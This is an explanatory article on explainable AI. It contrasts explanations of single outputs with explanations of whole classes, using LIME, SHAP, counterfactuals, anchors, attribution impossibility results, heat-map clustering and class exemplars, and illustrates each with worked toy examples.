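# Generic and Instance-Specific Explanations of AI Models

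## What is the difference between explaining one output and explaining a class of outputs?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. Most models in use today are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of multiplications, and nobody can tell why a model gave an output just by reading that arithmetic. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, try to explain these outputs. Some explanations cover a single output, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant. Others cover a class of outputs, such as what makes the model turn applicants down in general. The correct explanations in these two cases can involve entirely different features of the input.

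### Classifiers, scores and training data

Both questions are easiest to see in a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the model) until it classifies most of them correctly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, then produced both kinds of explanation for it.

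For each input, a classifier computes a score, or logit, for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a photograph scores 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for cat. The probability of dog is then about 87%. If the photograph is altered so that only the wolf score changes, falling to 0, the probability of dog rises to about 98%. Because a class's probability also depends on the scores of other classes, Simonyan and colleagues used scores rather than probabilities when they wanted an image that represented only one class.

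The training data cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a classifier can receive. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256 to the power of 10,000 possible images of 100 by 100 pixels. Nearly all of them look like noise, but the classifier will compute scores for any of them. An explanation can cover only the inputs that occur in the data, or it can also cover the rest.

### One case or a class of cases

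An instance-specific explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. It is often an attribution, which divides credit for the output among the parts of the input, as a heat map does over the pixels of a photograph. A generic explanation describes what makes a model give a certain kind of output, whatever the input.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) illustrates the difference with medical scans. One can ask which features of a particular scan led to its classification, or which features are generally associated with scans in a class. The wording of the second question is looser than the definition above, because a feature can be associated with a class in the data without affecting the score.

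The literature mostly calls instance-specific explanations local and generic ones global. The term "local" is used fairly consistently. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a local explanation at an input as a simple model that closely matches the original model within some radius of that input. So even a local explanation covers a small neighbourhood of inputs, and someone has to choose its size.

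The meaning of "global" is much less settled. In *Global vs Local Explanations*, a handbook entry by Francesca Pratesi and Riccardo Guidotti, a global explanation has to account for any decision the model could make. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, global methods describe average behaviour across a dataset. *GnnXemplar* (2025), a paper on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, uses "global" for one explanation per class. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use neither "global" nor "local". They write of the "interpretation" of a class and reserve "explanation" for a given example.

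A class-level account is narrower than an account of the whole model. A small classifier from *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) illustrates the difference. It picks an outing for a friend from the temperature (hot, mild or freezing) and the friend's favourite activity (climbing, reading or skiing). Of the nine combinations, the three with hot weather lead to the beach. Mild weather with climbing and freezing weather with skiing lead to the mountain, and the other four combinations lead to the cinema.

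Amgoud and Cooper call a set of feature values a global necessary reason for a class if the model assigns every input that lacks it to some other class. Hot weather is such a reason for the beach, and it fully explains when the model picks the beach. It doesn't explain how the model chooses between the mountain and the cinema. An explanation of one class leaves far more unexplained when the model has 1,000 classes, as the photograph network does.

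The mountain output has no global necessary reason, because its two combinations share no value. Each mountain case is still easy to explain on its own. For a climber on a mild day, any other temperature or any other activity would have changed the answer. A class of outputs can therefore lack a necessary reason even when every output in it has one.

Some explanations cover more than one case but less than a whole class. *ReasonX* (2026) describes group explanations, which cover a sub-population of similar inputs with the same prediction. *Dimensions of Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, shows why a group can be the better unit to explain. In its example, a single curve averaged over all days hides that the model predicts morning and evening peaks on working days and a late-morning peak on other days.

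### Real and synthesised material

An explanation's scope is the number of cases it covers. Scope is separate from the choice of which inputs to show the reader, which can be real or synthesised. A real exemplar is an input taken from a dataset and shown to represent a class or a unit (a neuron or channel inside the network). A synthesised exemplar serves the same purpose but is created by optimisation or with a generative model.

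In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) argue for using real examples. Their survey includes only examples drawn directly from the training data, on the grounds that these are plausible by definition and require no second model to explain the first. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, argues for synthetic examples. Searching a dataset and optimising an image from scratch can both show what a network responds to, but optimisation can separate the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with them. However, the article also notes that optimisation generally yields one extreme example, whereas a dataset can supply varied ones, from weak responses to strong.

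Several papers treat an explanation's scope and its use of real samples as a single choice. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) contrasts local methods, which explain individual data points, with a global method that it also calls data-independent. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) describes global explanations as covering the model as a whole, "independent of individual examples". Under either description, an explanation of a class cannot use real samples.

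An explanation of a class of outputs can use individual examples. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists representative samples of each class among global explanations. An explanation of a single output can also use an input that nobody recorded. The usual example is a counterfactual, which is an input altered as little as possible to make the model give a different output. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a photograph of a smiling face and a synthetic version of the same face without the smile.

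Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Real material | Synthesised material |
|---|---|---|
| **One case** | A heat map on a photograph, marking the pixels that most affected its score | A counterfactual version of the photograph, altered until the model's answer changes |
| **A class** | A typical photograph of the class, taken from the dataset | An image optimised to get the highest possible score for the class |

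The distinction between the columns is less sharp than it appears in the table. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) distinguishes counterfactuals built from feature values that occur in existing data from those generated by other means, such as interpolation. A data-based counterfactual may be a real record or a combination of real values that no record contains. Most methods for optimising images add a prior, which is a constraint or generative model that keeps the image close to natural ones. *Feature Visualization* notes that a strong enough prior makes optimisation resemble a search through the dataset.

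*ProDG* (2026) synthesises prototypes from a trained model's weights instead of its training data, for settings such as healthcare where privacy rules prevent access to that data.

### A toy model

A model with two inputs is small enough to explain completely. Call the inputs x1 and x2, and let each lie between 0 and 1. The score is

s = max(x1, 2·x2)

and the answer is yes when s is above 0.8. An input can therefore get a yes through x1, if x1 is above 0.8, or through x2, if x2 is above 0.4. In the data, however, x2 never exceeds 0.3. Twice 0.3 is 0.6, which falls short of the threshold, so every yes in the data comes from x1.

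For the sample (0.9, 0.1), x1 is 0.9 and twice x2 is 0.2. The larger value is 0.9, so the answer is yes. The instance-specific explanation is x1, and every test on this sample supports it. Lowering x1 to 0.8 changes the answer to no, while moving x2 anywhere between 0 and 1 leaves the answer unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues made their heat maps from the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, and the same method gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 here.

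To find the generic explanation, we search for the possible input with the highest score. Setting x2 to 1 makes the score 2 whatever the value of x1, because x1 cannot exceed 1. The generic explanation therefore includes x2 but not x1.

Both explanations of the one-line formula are correct, and they conflict only if someone takes them as answers to the same question. This sample got a yes because of x1, while x2 is what drives the score for yes as high as it can go.

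Each kind of explanation also leaves something out. Explaining the output for (0.9, 0.1) by x1 does not show that x2 alone can produce a yes, and neither would a heat map for any other yes in the data. That is a large omission, because if inputs were spread evenly over all possible values, 68% of them would get a yes, and about seven in ten of those would have an x1 too low to produce it.

The optimised input leaves out the opposite fact, that x1 was responsible for every yes on record. A person who got a yes with (0.9, 0.1) and was told that the model responds to x2 would misunderstand their own result. The optimised input also does not show the threshold, because it sets x2 to its maximum of 1 when 0.41 would have been enough.

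The other two cells of the table suggest that the disagreement is not due to scope, meaning whether an explanation covers one case or a class. A class-level explanation can use real data, such as the highest-scoring sample in the dataset. That sample gets its score from x1, because x2 can contribute at most 0.6, so this generic explanation agrees with the heat map.

The counterfactual for a single output can depend on whether the search includes synthesised inputs. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest input with a different output, and the search can cover either the training data or all possible inputs. Suppose a sample with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3 gets a score of 0.6 and a no. Among all possible inputs, the smallest change that produces a yes is raising x2 to just above 0.4. Raising x1 to just above 0.8 would also work, but that change is three times as large. No sample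 in the data has an x2 above 0.3, so a search of the data returns a sample with a high x1 instead.

In these examples the answer changes when the material changes but not when only the scope does, though this pattern does not always hold. The nearest input to (0.9, 0.1) that gets a no is (0.8, 0.1), which is synthesised but points to x1 again. The answer depends on whether the inputs considered include any with x2 above 0.4, which synthesis allows but does not guarantee.

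*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* defines a global explanation as a simple model that matches the original over a "task-relevant region" of inputs, so the explanation depends on which region is chosen. If the region is the range of the data, the rule "yes if x1 is above 0.8" reproduces every answer. If it is the whole range of possible inputs, the rule must also include "or x2 is above 0.4". Both rules satisfy the definition. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) uses a probability distribution over inputs instead of a region, and somebody has to supply that distribution too.

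Which region is relevant depends on why x2 stays below 0.3 in the data, and that can't be determined from the formula for s. If x2 is a sensor reading that physically cannot go higher, it doesn't matter in practice that a high x2 can produce a yes. If the data just come from a period when x2 was low, the model may later receive an input such as (0.2, 0.5), and it will answer yes for a reason that no sample in the data could have illustrated.

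## How is one output explained, and does the explanation hold for other cases?

A model computes a single score for a real input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and that score alone can't show which features mattered. Most methods for explaining one output therefore run the model on altered copies of the input and compare the scores. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all do this, but they alter the input differently and report different things.

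### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input by a much simpler one. It needs only the model's scores, not its weights. The steps are:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies with random parts missing. In a photograph, a missing patch turns grey.
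3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of x the copy keeps. The weight πx(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink as that distance grows. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues make infinite when g uses more than a chosen number of parts.

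Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, from 0 to 1. It gives "not bad" 0.9, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.5 and an empty text 0.5. If all four texts have equal weight, the best-fitting sum is 0.3, plus 0.4 if "not" is present and 0 if "bad" is present. If the full text has weight 1, each single word 1/2 and the empty text 1/4, the coefficients become 0.53 for "not" and 0.13 for "bad". The explanation therefore depends on σ, which determines the weights.

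LIME can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. In a separate test on classifiers simple enough for the important features to be known, LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

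An explanation can describe an output only in terms of the features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. Removing patches of a photograph can't explain that output, because every patch is sepia-toned.

### Shapley values

With equal weights, the simple model above predicts 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for "not bad", but the real score is 0.9. Shapley values don't leave this gap. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used them to divide a model's score among features and called the method SHAP.

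SHAP starts from the average score over a background, which is usually a set of ordinary inputs. It then fixes the features of the explained input one at a time and records how much each one moves the average. The size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. For a model with M features, the attribution of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

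The sum is over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep their values and the other features take theirs from the background. With two features, both weights are 1/2.

For example, suppose a loan model multiplies an applicant's income by their savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 3 scores 12. The background consists of two earlier applicants, one with an income of 2 and savings of 1, and the other with no income and savings of 3.

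| Features fixed | Inputs the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 1) and (0, 3) | 1 |
| Income | (4, 1) and (4, 3) | 8 |
| Savings | (2, 3) and (0, 3) | 3 |
| Both | (4, 3) | 12 |

Income adds 8 − 1 = 7 if it comes first and 12 − 3 = 9 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 8. Savings add 3 − 1 = 2 if they come first and 12 − 8 = 4 if they come second, so their attribution is 3. The two attributions sum to 11, the difference between the applicant's score and the background average.

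If the background is instead one applicant with no income and no savings, income and savings get 6 each. Neither pair of numbers is wrong, because they explain the same applicant's score relative to different people.

In Lundberg and Lee's definition, missing features take values that tend to occur with the known ones. To simplify the calculation, the table and much of the commonly used software treat features as independent, so they may combine a high income with savings that high earners rarely have. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so for models with many features the software estimates the sum from a sample.

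Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express the score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the score, missing features must get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also found a way to weight the altered copies so that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values, which it doesn't do with its usual distance-based weights.

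None of these conditions covers how the score would change if the applicant's income or savings changed. Another £10,000 of income would raise this applicant's score by 3, while the same amount of savings would raise it by 4. Increasing savings would therefore help more, even though the attribution for savings is less than half that of income.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual addresses that question directly. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. To find such a statement, they search for an input x′ that solves

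min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real input x. In practice the search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance d strongly affects which counterfactuals are found, as Wachter and colleagues showed with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with ordinary squared distance the search returned impossible values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, two of the students got counterfactuals with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grades vary over a much smaller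 range than exam scores, so even extreme changes in grades added little to the distance. Dividing each change by the feature's spread in the data brought the grades back to ordinary values.

When race was restricted to 0 or 1, every counterfactual for a black student changed race to white, which is good evidence that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but this isn't evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual shows only some of the features an output depends on. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. An applicant may be unable to make the change described in one but able to make the change described in another.

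### Real cases explained with artificial inputs

All three methods explain a real input, but their evidence comes largely from artificial inputs. LIME uses photographs with parts greyed out, the loan calculation uses two invented applicants, (4, 1) and (2, 3), and most counterfactuals are synthetic.

Explanations that rely on artificial inputs can mislead when the model responds strangely to those inputs. If a network associates grey areas with fog, LIME will measure the effect of apparent fog along with the effect of removing a patch. Counterfactuals for images have a worse problem. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the same kind of search produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for people to notice that still flip a classifier's output. The resulting image is extremely close to the original but slightly outside the range of real images, so it is nearly useless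 as a reason for the output, even though it describes the model correctly.

Some methods don't alter the input. One uses the gradient, the derivative from which Simonyan and colleagues made their heat maps. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score among the neurons in the last layer according to their contributions, then divides each share the same way, layer by layer, back to the pixels. Relevance propagation still has an implicit reference point. Lundberg and Lee treat the method as a comparison with a state in which every neuron's activation is zero.

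Requiring a real input when explaining a single case does not ensure that the evidence for the explanation is realistic, because that evidence can still come from artificial samples.

### How far an explanation reaches

LIME's coefficients for "not bad" give "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied them to "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make that review more positive too. Ribeiro and colleagues stated that a feature can matter near one input but not in general, or the reverse. However, LIME's output doesn't include how far from the input the explanation stays valid.

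Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, proposed testing whether an explanation holds for nearby inputs by drawing new points around the explained input and checking how well the explanation predicts the model's output there. They contrast this with the more common check, which compares the explanation's prediction with the model's output only at the original input. An explanation that gives every feature a coefficient of zero and always predicts the model's output at the original input passes the common check perfectly, though it explains nothing. Its error at nearby points can be arbitrarily large.

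Plumb and colleagues also note that local explanations tend to miss thresholds. If a score stays flat as a feature changes and then jumps, an explanation computed on the flat part gives that feature no weight, even though crossing the threshold would change the score. Their method, MAPLE, weights each training point by its relevance to the explained case. If the relevant points lie mostly to one side of that case, there is probably a threshold nearby. The same weights help decide whether an existing explanation suits a new case. If the new case would be very unlikely among the points relevant to the original case, it needs a different explanation.

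An explanation may also fail to carry over when the same model is retrained. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, compared networks trained on the same data for the same task from different random starting points. All the networks performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. This is a different test from predicting behaviour on new patients, since it changes the model and keeps the task. A hospital that retrains its model therefore shouldn't assume that the old explanations still apply.

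### Anchors: rules with a stated reach

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains an output with a rule that is almost always enough to produce it, instead of with coefficients. For a review that contains the words "not bad", the anchor is that both words are present. If they are, the model will almost certainly classify the review as positive, whatever the other words are. If either is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the reader knows that it can't be used to predict the model's output.

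Two numbers describe an anchor A. Both depend on a distribution D of altered copies of the input:

- Precision is the share of copies satisfying A for which the model gives the same output as for the original.
- Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy A.

The algorithm searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a chosen level, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one by one, keeping the ten most promising rules at each stage. Because it estimates precision from samples, it guarantees only with high probability that the rule reaches the required level.

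Ribeiro and colleagues then simulated users who took an explanation of one case and applied it to new ones. They used three datasets, on income, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. Users who applied LIME's coefficients to every new case predicted the model's output correctly 66% to 81% of the time. Users with anchors were right 93% to 99.7% of the time, but they made a prediction only when the anchor applied. A single anchor covered 1% to 29% of new cases on average.

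Neither LIME nor anchors had consistently higher coverage when the simulated users ignored LIME's weaker predictions, using a cut-off tuned to match the precision of anchors. Real users couldn't have tuned this cut-off, because they would have needed the answers for the test cases. Anchors mainly add a clear signal of when to stop generalising, which also helped the 26 students in a follow-up study.

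Anchors work poorly near a decision boundary. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 57%, the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age band and occupation, so it applies to hardly anyone else. Two anchors with different outputs can also apply to the same new case, though Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare.

A precision of 95% also applies only to cases drawn from D. For tables, D consisted of rows resampled from a validation dataset, so it resembled the real cases quite closely. For photographs, it consisted of images that kept the patches named in the anchor and had another image laid over the rest. One anchor for "beagle" held for pictures of a beagle's face underwater, in the sky and on a human body. Such pictures show that the network doesn't need to see legs, but a precision computed from them is weak evidence of how often the anchor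 holds for ordinary photographs of dogs.

### What attributions cannot show

Whether a reader can work out the model's behaviour from an attribution is partly a mathematical question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the background (which they call the baseline).
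- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

One feature is enough to see the difficulty. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, and take three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

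- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1, and keeps rising.
- The second climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing 1 at x = 1.
- The third climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

Completeness requires the same attribution for all three, 1 − 0 = 1. Near the input, though, raising x increases the first output, decreases the second and leaves the third unchanged. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which of these will happen.

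The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours near the input apart, such as rising and falling, by any rule that uses only the attribution. Call the rule's specificity its lowest chance of a correct verdict over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the lowest chance over all models with the second. For every complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

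A coin toss achieves equality, since it is right half the time in both cases. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee more.

The theorem assumes that the background includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image or a set of training examples normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

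The obvious objection to the theorem is that it is a worst-case result. It covers every model the class could contain, while training produces only some of them. If training favoured models that behave similarly near the input and far from it, attributions would be informative in practice. In reply, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of random polynomials with a suitable background, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each.

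Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions could show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. For both tasks, they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

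The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps than it may appear, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read a heat map by region. A map could be nearly useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still correctly highlight a watermark. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, because people read SHAP values for income or age one at a time.

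The theorem doesn't rule out reliable answers in every case. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, because each feature in a linear model has the same effect everywhere. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, since it depends only on the model near the input. A user can also skip attributions and run the model many times on the changes that matter. For a fairly smooth model, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for testing a specific suspicion but not for an open-ended search.

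*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of features is correlated. It proposes giving one attribution to the group instead of dividing the credit among its features. The paper also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. This seems unfair given their results on repeated runs, although those results replace attributions rather than trying to repair them, as grouping does.

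An attribution can also be right about the model but misleading about the data. Suppose one sensor reading is the temperature plus electrical noise, and a second reading is the noise alone. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so its output depends on the second reading even though that reading is unrelated to temperature. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals all assign importance to such features. That correctly explains the model's output, but someone who used the explanation to learn what correlates with temperature would wrongly conclude that the second reading does.

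### Combining explanations of many cases

If one explanation applies to only a few cases, the natural response is to collect many explanations. Reading them all is impractical for a large dataset, so someone has to select some or summarise them.

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, chooses a small, varied set of cases. It puts the coefficients from their explanations in a table with one row per case and one column per feature. A feature's importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients, so a feature that helps explain many cases ranks high. SP-LIME then adds cases one at a time, choosing the case whose explanation adds the most important features not yet covered. The total importance covered is always at least 63% of the best possible total.

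Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers. The classifiers were equally accurate on the validation data, but one relied more on misleading features. The simulated users chose the better classifier more often with cases selected by SP-LIME than with random cases, especially when they saw only a few.

A common alternative is to average the attributions across cases, but a feature's positive and negative attributions can cancel out. In "not bad", the word "not" had a coefficient of +0.4. Suppose the same model gives "not good" 0.1, "good" 0.9, and "not" and the empty text 0.5 as before. The same calculation gives "not" a coefficient of −0.4. Its average over the two reviews is (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0, although "not" receives all of the attribution in both.

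Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which shows that the word matters but not that its effect reverses. SP-LIME also uses absolute values. Once it has picked "not bad", it counts the feature "not" as covered, so "not good" adds nothing to the total, and the reader may never see the case where the sign is negative.

Grouping similar cases before averaging avoids some of this. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, call the result a cohort explanation. They illustrate it with a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have had it. Across all patients, age is the more important feature. Within groups the picture differs:

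- For young patients with many affected relatives, both features matter.
- For young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, only age matters.
- For older patients, neither does, because no small change would alter the prediction.

Meng and colleagues point out that averaging ready-made explanations within each group isn't enough. LIME and SHAP use inputs from outside the group, so two models that treat the group identically can still get different explanations for it. The same dependence on distant inputs underlies the impossibility theorem. CohEx therefore recomputes every explanation using only members of the group, forms new groups from the results, and repeats until the grouping stops improving. The user chooses roughly how many groups to expect.

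However, restricting the background in this way changes what SHAP explains. It now explains differences within the group and no longer shows why the group's members got a high or low score. For example, if the model gives the same score for every combination of feature values found in the group, SHAP gives every feature zero.

### The horse classifier

Photographs are harder to combine than tables, because a patch in one picture has no counterpart in the next. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, dealt with this by clustering heat maps. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

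1. Compute a heat map for every image of interest, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heat maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look for groups that stand clearly apart, and have a person inspect them.

One study examined heat maps from a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was an older type based on Fisher vectors rather than a neural network, and it recognised horses about as well as the best models of its kind. The heat maps for horse images formed four groups. One group centred on horses and riders, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide photographs.

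About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, and images of other classes rarely did. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing. They couldn't detect the problem from the accuracy figures, because the test images had the same tags as the training images.

Heat maps alone don't prove that the tag caused the output, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the classifier's score for horse but barely affected a neural network trained for the same task. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's output from car to horse. Although the edited Ferrari is an artificial input, it gives much stronger evidence than another real horse photograph would have.

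The neural network also had a fault. The developers had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network had learned to use this padding. Clustering revealed the fault after Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed it when looking through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

In *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026), Anders, Neumann and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with new software. The horse heat maps again contained small groups separate from the main one, and the images in one small group shared a copyright notice. The bird heat maps formed a single, fairly uniform group.

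### Why combined explanations miss what the sample lacks

A heat map requires an image, so clustering can find only the strategies that the chosen images trigger. If Lapuschkin and colleagues had used only horse photographs without tags, no group would have centred on the tag. The classifier would have looked sound but would still have called the tagged Ferrari a horse. Likewise, the uniform bird group shows only that the birds in this collection produce similar heat maps, and the classifier may have other ways of recognising birds.

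Finding a rarer feature takes a larger sample. If a fifth of the horse photographs have tags, ten chosen at random will include at least one tag about 89% of the time. If a feature appears in only one image in a thousand, a random sample of ten will not include it 99% of the time, so clustering the whole dataset is a real improvement. Neither approach can find a feature that appears in none of the images.

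Clustering can also miss a strategy that is present in the sample. A heat map shows which region of an input matters to the model, but not which property of that region matters. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a highlighted T-wave in an electrocardiogram, which could mean that the model responds to the wave's height, shape or timing. Clustering may therefore group together two strategies that use different properties of the same region.

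Methods that alter the input can go somewhat beyond the data, as the counterfactual search in the toy model did when it raised x2. But a search that starts from (0.75, 0.1) finds a smaller change in x1 and stops there. The search reveals the role of x2 only if someone happens to ask about a case close enough to the unseen region.

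## Which real examples can stand for a whole class?

Clustering heat maps still leaves people with groups of pictures to look through. A much shorter way to explain a class is to show one or a few real examples, such as a single photograph for "dog". Several reasonable rules for choosing these examples select different ones.

### Average, typical, extreme and distinctive members

Four candidates come up again and again:

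- The average is the mean of each feature over all members of the class. Usually no real input has these values.
- A typical member is a real input that lies close to the other members.
- An extreme member is the one with the highest score for the class.
- A distinctive member is the one least like the members of other classes.

A class may have no single point that represents it properly. For example, suppose a model scores two features with s = max(x1, x2) and gives a yes above 0.8, and the only real examples that get a yes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5 and gets a no, so it isn't in the class. Either real example is a correct member, but (1, 0) doesn't show that x2 can produce a yes, and (0, 1) doesn't show that x1 can.

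A larger class shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose 100 inputs get a yes, with 80 at (0.9, 0), 10 at (1, 0) and 10 at (0, 0.9), and every input that gets a no is at (0.7, 0).

| Rule | Point chosen | Score | Share of the class at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.82, 0.09) | 0.82 | 0% |
| Typical | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 80% |
| Extreme | (1, 0) | 1 | 10% |
| Distinctive | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 10% |

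The average gets a yes this time because most of the class lies on one side. Of the four, only the distinctive member shows the second way to get a yes, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as typical.

Distinctiveness can also depend on the model's scores instead of the features. Suppose a classifier with two classes scores one photograph 9 for dog and 8 for wolf, and another 6 for dog and 1 for wolf. The first is the more extreme example of a dog because its dog score is higher, but softmax gives it only a 73% probability of being a dog, compared with more than 99% for the second.

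### How people read an example

People don't follow a single rule for good examples either. A feature can make an example a good one because many members of the category share it or because it serves a goal. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the ideal food to eat on a diet has zero calories, even though hardly any food that people eat on diets does. Psychologists, including Lawrence Barsalou in a 1985 study, later found that ideals also play a central role in ordinary taxonomic categories and social categories. A reader may therefore accept a model's highest-scoring dog as a good example without noticing that it is unusual.

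Exemplars also tend to come with a caption, such as "this neuron detects song titles". Linguists call a sentence of this form a generic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that a generic states a generalisation without indicating how many members of the class it covers. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. People also accept "Ducks lay eggs" but reject "Ducks are female", even though more ducks are female than lay eggs.

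*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 experiment in which Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested how people use generics about invented animals. Some participants read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers and judged whether the same sentence was true. The estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentages at which people accepted the sentence averaged about 70%.

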